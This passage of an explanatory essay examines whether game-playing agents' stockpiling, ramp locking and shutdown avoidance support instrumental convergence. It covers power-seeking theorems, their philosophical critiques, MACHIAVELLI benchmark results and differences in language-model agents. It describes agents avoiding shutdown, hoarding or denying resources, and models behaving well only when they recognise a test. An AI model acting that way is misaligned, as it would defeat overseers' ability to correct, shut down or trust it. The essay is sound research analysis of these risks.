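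Both groups of agents then face new jobs with materials they have never seen, in worlds where nothing breaks. Each agent gets five attempts at each world, as it did in training, and only the fifth counts. In some test worlds, the agent can collect spares without delaying the job, because the last part can't begin until late in the episode. In others, the time limit is tight and fetching spares makes failure more likely.

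The measure is the number of units an agent picks up beyond what the job uses, leaving out any that lay directly on its path. The baseline is the same count for the control group. Researchers should also test both groups in fresh worlds where material does break, to see how much extra stockpiling the training produced in the first place. The share that remains in the new games is then

carry-over = (S − C in the new games) / (S − C where material breaks)

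where S and C are the average surpluses of the stockpiling and control groups. Made-up results might look like this:

| Test worlds | Stockpiling group | Control group | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material breaks | 6.0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| New game, spares are free | 3.8 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| New game, spares cost time | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

These agents would have a weak habit, because they keep gathering spares when they have nothing better to do but stop when it could make them fail the job. A carry-over of 0.60 in the last row would be good evidence of a general habit and much more worrying, especially if the stockpiling group also finished fewer jobs than the control group. Values near zero in both kinds of new game would be evidence against a general habit, provided the agents still finished most of the jobs. Otherwise, they might have gathered no spares only because they didn't recognise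 the new material as useful.

Researchers should decide before the test how much carry-over would count as a habit, perhaps 0.25, and train at least ten agents in each group. Thousands of episodes from one agent would give a precise figure for that agent, but they wouldn't show how often training produces the habit.

The same experiment could test denial by replacing the material with tools. One group of agents would train against rivals that need the tools, and the control group would train against rivals that play equally well without them. In a new game with new tools, both groups would play against a rival that can't use the tools, then with a partner that shares the agent's reward. The experiment would measure the share of tools that the agent makes unavailable to the other player. The partner is the harder test because locking the tools away would lower the agent's own reward.

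The number of training games probably matters as well. An agent that has stockpiled in only one game may have learned only that extra planks are useful. An agent trained on a thousand games with different materials would mainly learn that having more than the task needs is useful. Researchers could train agents on one, ten and a thousand games and test whether the habit carries over more as the number rises. If it does, most of the well-known cases, which come from narrow training, would understate how readily agents trained on many different tasks carry such habits into new ones.

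## Asking whether the behaviour would serve many goals or only one

A hider that locks ramps is pursuing one goal, staying out of sight, in one kind of arena. This does not establish instrumental convergence, which is a claim about most goals in many worlds. Showing that the agent also locks ramps in new games would not be enough, because an agent may keep a habit even where it is useless. Researchers would have to show that agents with quite different goals would also gain from locking the ramps.

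Locking the ramps doesn't serve every goal. An agent rewarded for keeping a stack of boxes intact gains from locking them only if another player would use one to reach the stack. An agent rewarded for climbing as high as possible needs to use the ramps, and one rewarded for standing still can ignore them. Whether locking serves most goals depends on which goals we count, and several researchers have tried to make that count precise.

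### Power as what an agent could achieve

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues fix the rules of a world and vary the reward. They define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor and V\* is the highest return the agent could get from s under R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front stops the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

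In a simple made-up world, an agent starts with three options: it can shut itself down, enter a small room or enter a large room. It can never go back. The small room leads to one exit state and the large room leads to three. Shutdown and the exit states are permanent, and the agent receives the reward of the state it is in at every step. Each state's reward is a fixed number chosen at random between 0 and 1.

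| First move | Possible final states | Power after the move | Share of reward functions that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Enter the small room | 1 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Enter the large room | 3 | 3/4 | 3/5 |

The power figures use the standard result that the highest of n such random numbers is n/(n + 1) on average. The last column is for an agent that maximises only its long-run average reward. This agent heads for the best of the five final states, and each is equally likely to be the best, so four reward functions in five favour staying on.

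The small room gives the agent no more power than shutdown does. In this theory, shutting down is a poor choice for most goals only because it leaves the agent with a single option, so survival has no special value.

The result doesn't depend on random numbers between 0 and 1. If the five final states have rewards of 9, 5, 3, 2 and 1 in some order, only 24 of the 120 possible orders put the 9 on shutdown. Turner and colleagues use rearrangements like these to define "most". They prove that if one set of final states contains a copy of another, at least as many rearrangements favour ending in the larger set as in the smaller one. In their example, at least half the rearrangements therefore favour avoiding shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raised that bound to three-quarters.

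How much the agent values later rewards also matters. If the agent in the small world cared only about its next reward, it would be equally likely to prefer each of the three first moves, and the large room would lose its advantage.

### Which of the three behaviours this covers

The theorem fits termination avoidance best. Turner and colleagues apply it to Pac-Man by keeping the maze and the ghosts but replacing the score with other rewards. Most of these rewards favour avoiding immediate death, because a living player can still reach thousands of other lasting situations.

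However, this proof is about ideal players, and it treats "game over" as a state where the agent keeps collecting reward. When a real training episode ends, the reward usually stops, so it matters whether the other rewards are positive or negative, as in the arithmetic of stalling. If shutdown in the small world gives a reward of 0 and each of the four exit states gives a random reward drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, shutdown is best only when all four are negative, which happens one time in sixteen.

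Hoarding has weaker support, because the step to accumulating resources is only a conjecture. Denial has even weaker support, because Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand whether or when agents that seek power in their sense would disempower others. Anyone who cites the theorem to explain ramp locking therefore claims more than Turner and colleagues do.

### What changes for trained agents

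Because the goals of trained agents are not a random sample, Krakovna and Kramar consider only goals that fit what the agent did in training. In CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit. Training does not determine the agent's preferences about states it never visited.

Suppose such an agent meets an off switch in an unfamiliar place, and its goal happens to favour pressing the switch. Krakovna and Kramar swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for another unvisited state, one that the agent could return to repeatedly. The new goal fits the training equally well, because the swap changes nothing the agent saw in training. But the agent can now collect the larger reward many times instead of only once, so it no longer presses the switch.

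If n states allow this swap, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals consistent with the training favour avoiding shutdown. That is at least 75% with three such states and at least 99% with 99.

The swap works only if the agent's discount factor γ is high enough that its discounted visits to the other state add up to more than one. If the agent first reaches that state on step three and returns every five steps, the total is γ²/(1 − γ⁵), which is about 2 when γ is 0.9 but only 0.26 when γ is 0.5.

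Krakovna and Kramar list their other assumptions openly:

- The agent learns a goal during training, and every goal that fits the training is equally likely.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative.
- The agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training.

The assumption of equal likelihood seems the hardest to defend. In unfamiliar levels, the agent in Keys and Chests kept collecting keys, which had been useful in training, rather than acquiring an arbitrary new preference. If learned goals usually extend familiar preferences like this, counting all compatible goals equally could badly mislead in either direction.

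The proof also requires that shutdown be new to the agent. The StarCraft agent that lifted its buildings had lost many games during training, so the theorem does not explain its stalling. The theorem would apply more naturally to the experiment suggested earlier, in which researchers give a trained agent an unfamiliar button that ends the game, provided they have not already taught the agent what the button does.

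### Whether counting goals predicts anything

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the theorems don't support the conclusion people want to draw from them. He separates three claims: that some things, such as money, would help with many goals; that many agents would pursue those things; and that many would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

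Experiments with game agents can't test this objection, because the agents usually have no goal beyond the game's. A hider loses no reward by being unfair to a seeker. Its behaviour shows what an agent does when one goal outweighs everything else, but not how often agents with several goals would behave the same way.

Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown is different from seizing resources. A defender could reply that an agent trying to stay on has a reason to weaken anyone able to switch it off. Thorstad accepts that this argument would work if agents saw disempowering people as necessary for avoiding shutdown, but nobody has shown that they would. The StarCraft agent modestly supports his objection, since it avoided defeat by moving out of reach and took nothing from its opponent.

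Another of his objections replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In the small world above, replacing shutdown with sixteen dream states would make twenty final states in all, and 80% of rearrangements would favour Dreamland. If the counting argument is sound, engineers could make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. But a sensible agent might treat all the dreams as much the same, in which case the number of states would not predict its choice, and the argument about shutdown would be undermined for the same reason.

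The best reply is probably to accept that a sensible agent would treat the dreams alike and to restrict the claim to goals about the outside world. An agent that wants to fetch coffee gets none in any of the sixteen dreams, so the dreams should count as one outcome, while differences in the outside world still matter to it. This preserves a version of the theorem, but its defender must then argue that training tends to produce goals about the outside world, which counting states cannot establish.

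Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, so we learn little about what it will do by rearranging them. In his example, swapping the values he places on helping an old lady across the street and robbing her would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he was lucky to turn out otherwise. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but they answer that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem provides a better answer, because its goals are at least ones that the same training could have produced.

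Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, questions the step from keeping options open to disempowering people. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that getting rid of other agents can close off options because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. Hide-and-seek doesn't have this drawback. Hiders have nothing to gain from seekers, so a hider that walls them in loses no useful options.

### When options can be ranked without knowing the goal

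Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis and shows where it stops being useful. He treats an agent's power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. He then imagines an agent with a randomly generated goal, with no outcome favoured in advance, that always maximises its expected success.

If one option lets the agent do everything another allows and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the option widens the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Gallow had complained that some definitions of power make it valuable by definition. Tarsney concedes that his first results are elementary, but they imply that agents would give something up for power, and his definition doesn't refer to what the agent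 wants.

Real options are rarely this easy to compare, because gaining one ability usually means losing another. Even in Keys and Chests, fetching a spare key adds some options but removes others, because it takes steps that the agent could have spent opening a chest.

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals. With four possible outcomes, his example gives the agent two options. It can rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or it can raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. These are the expected values for two kinds of agent:

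| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent dislikes only one outcome and wants protection from it, while the other agent likes only one outcome and wants a better chance of reaching it. Without knowing which kind of agent we face, we can't say which option gives it more useful power. The choice between guarding against an opponent and building up resources can have a similar structure, so evidence that one agent denies others access is a poor guide to whether an agent with a different goal would.

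The ranking problem largely disappears for an agent that could get close to absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would have reason to seek such power, unless doing so required very large sacrifices or its prospects were already good. Tarsney expects convergence to be less informative about agents in a world with many competing powers, where seeking power is risky.

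Some game arenas are closer to the first case. The hiders that walled in seekers who couldn't yet move gave up little to gain almost complete control of the arena, and there was no third party to object. We should expect denial to be unusually attractive in such arenas.

Tarsney also points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If friends ordering pizza would all defer to whoever spoke first, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way, and most competitive games are designed to put players in that position.

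### Text games that score power

Experiments across many games test the general claim more directly than experiments in a single game. MACHIAVELLI is a benchmark of 134 text-based games in which an agent reads a scene and picks an action from a list. Labels on the scenes and actions record game points, harm to others and gains in power. Over a playthrough, the power score adds up physical energy, money, effects on other characters' well-being and social influence.

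Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, ran agents on ten of the benchmark's test games, chosen because they covered the most kinds of ethical violation. They scaled the power scores so that an agent choosing actions at random scores 100.

| Agent | Game points | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 11.98 | 100 |
| Trained on game reward | 29.67 | 163.67 |
| Trained on game reward, with a penalty for harm and power-seeking | 27.65 | 106.31 |
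| LLaMA 2 7B, a small language model, not trained on the games | 12.84 | 100.96 |

Training on reward raised the power score by about 64%. The penalty removed nine-tenths of that increase but reduced the agent's points by only 7%. Most of the extra power therefore seems unnecessary for scoring well, which makes it look more like hoarding than sound investment.

Longer playthroughs might explain some of the increase, because the score is a sum over scenes and a better player may see more of them. Harm and rule-breaking also rose, with trespassing nearly doubling. But the agent trained with the penalty earned almost as many points without the extra power, so longer play probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

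The language model's low power score is weak evidence of restraint. It earned hardly more points than random play, so it may have been bad at the games.

Mujtaba and colleagues also tried steering the reward-trained agent after training by mixing its choices with those of classifiers that recognise unwanted actions. An equal mix reduced power to about 96 but also cut points to about 16. The agent could score well with less power if it was trained under the penalty, but not if its choices were restricted only after training.

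The benchmark still does not fully test convergence. Its goals come from human-written stories, in which gaining money or influence may itself earn points. The goal and the world also change together from one game to the next. Its score measures the power an agent has gained, whereas Turner and colleagues measure what an agent could achieve from its current state.

### Holding the world fixed and changing the goal

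A direct test would train many agents with different goals in the same world. Two experiments described earlier did part of this by varying the goals. The maze agents that learned to reach particular coloured shapes had nothing to hoard or deny. The XLand agents had real rivals, but their worlds varied as well as their goals.

The hide-and-seek arena would suit the missing experiment. Researchers could write 200 random goals about the positions of boxes, ramps and players, and train a separate agent on each. The opponents would also need random goals, so that some would have no reason to interfere. Researchers would then measure the share of agents that lock more ramps than untrained agents do. With 200 agents, a share near 50% would be accurate to about seven percentage points.

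If only agents with hiding-like goals locked ramps, ramp locking would just be a good strategy for hiding. It would be evidence of convergence within that arena if most of the 200 agents did it. Researchers would have to publish the list of goals, because goals involving contested objects would almost automatically lead agents to deny those objects to opponents. They would also need to run the test in several arenas before making claims about many environments.

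### What the authors who cite games claim

People who cite game cases in support of the general thesis often claim more than the main papers do. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* uses the locked ramps in hide-and-seek as an illustration, but they would not count as the kind of power-seeking that worries its author, Joseph Carlsmith. He means efforts to gain and keep power that designers didn't intend and that come from a problem with the system's objectives, as quoted in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023). The designers of hide-and-seek supplied the lock and expected hiders to use it on ramps, and the hiders' objective was working as planned. The review found the conceptual argument for power-seeking strong but the empirical evidence weak at the time.

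*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) cites StarCraft II as evidence of how capable neural networks have become, not as evidence that they seek power. It cites the surplus keys as an example of goal misgeneralization. Its argument that many goals encourage power-seeking relies on Bostrom's thesis, the theorems, tests of language models and the text games.

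Ngo and colleagues make one argument that connects hoarding in games to more general systems. They argue only that training on many tasks could reinforce a goal of acquiring resources, since many real tasks require them. The key collector makes this mechanism plausible, but it does not show that the habit would form across varied tasks.

### How language-model agents differ

The language-model agents of 2025 and 2026 differ from these game agents in ways that weaken inferences from either kind to the other. One difference is pretraining on human text, which may lead a model to express a wish for power that it never acts on, as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* points out. Ngo and colleagues cite a study in which larger models, and models with more training on human feedback, expressed more desire to acquire resources and keep their goals. Those answers are hard to interpret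 because the models may never act on them, whereas a hider that drags a ramp away shows actual behaviour.

Thorstad thinks that pretraining makes the key-collecting mistake less likely. When he suggested collecting keys without opening chests, GPT-4o rejected the idea as inefficient. But explaining a mistake is easier than avoiding it over a long task. The language-model agent described earlier often drifted towards a key that had no use, which is a small reason not to take a model's explanation as a guide to its behaviour.

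Pretraining also gives a language model information that no hide-and-seek agent has, including that people train, test and can switch off systems like it. Ngo and colleagues argue that a capable model with a misaligned goal could behave well in training because it expects good behaviour to protect that goal. A game agent's good behaviour in a test is fairly simple to interpret, since the agent cannot tell that it is being tested. A language model might behave well in a test either because it lacks the tendency or because it recognised the test.

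Language models also train on far more tasks than game-playing agents do. Thorstad expects this wider experience to correct mistakes learned from narrow training, as a better mix of levels did for the key collector. Ngo and colleagues agree that it would remove many accidental associations, but argue that resources are useful in so many tasks that this association might get stronger. Game results can't settle the disagreement, because most of the agents trained on a single game. The proposed experiment with one, ten and a thousand stockpiling games would address it more directly.

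Finally, language-model agents can work in open-ended environments. Money and computing power have many uses, so they are closer than the two ramps in hide-and-seek to the kind of resource that Tarsney expects almost any agent to want. Games may therefore understate the incentive to acquire resources. But an agent working among people is also subject to laws, faces owners and rivals who can respond, and may need their cooperation later, so hide-and-seek probably makes denying resources to others seem to have fewer drawbacks than it would elsewhere.
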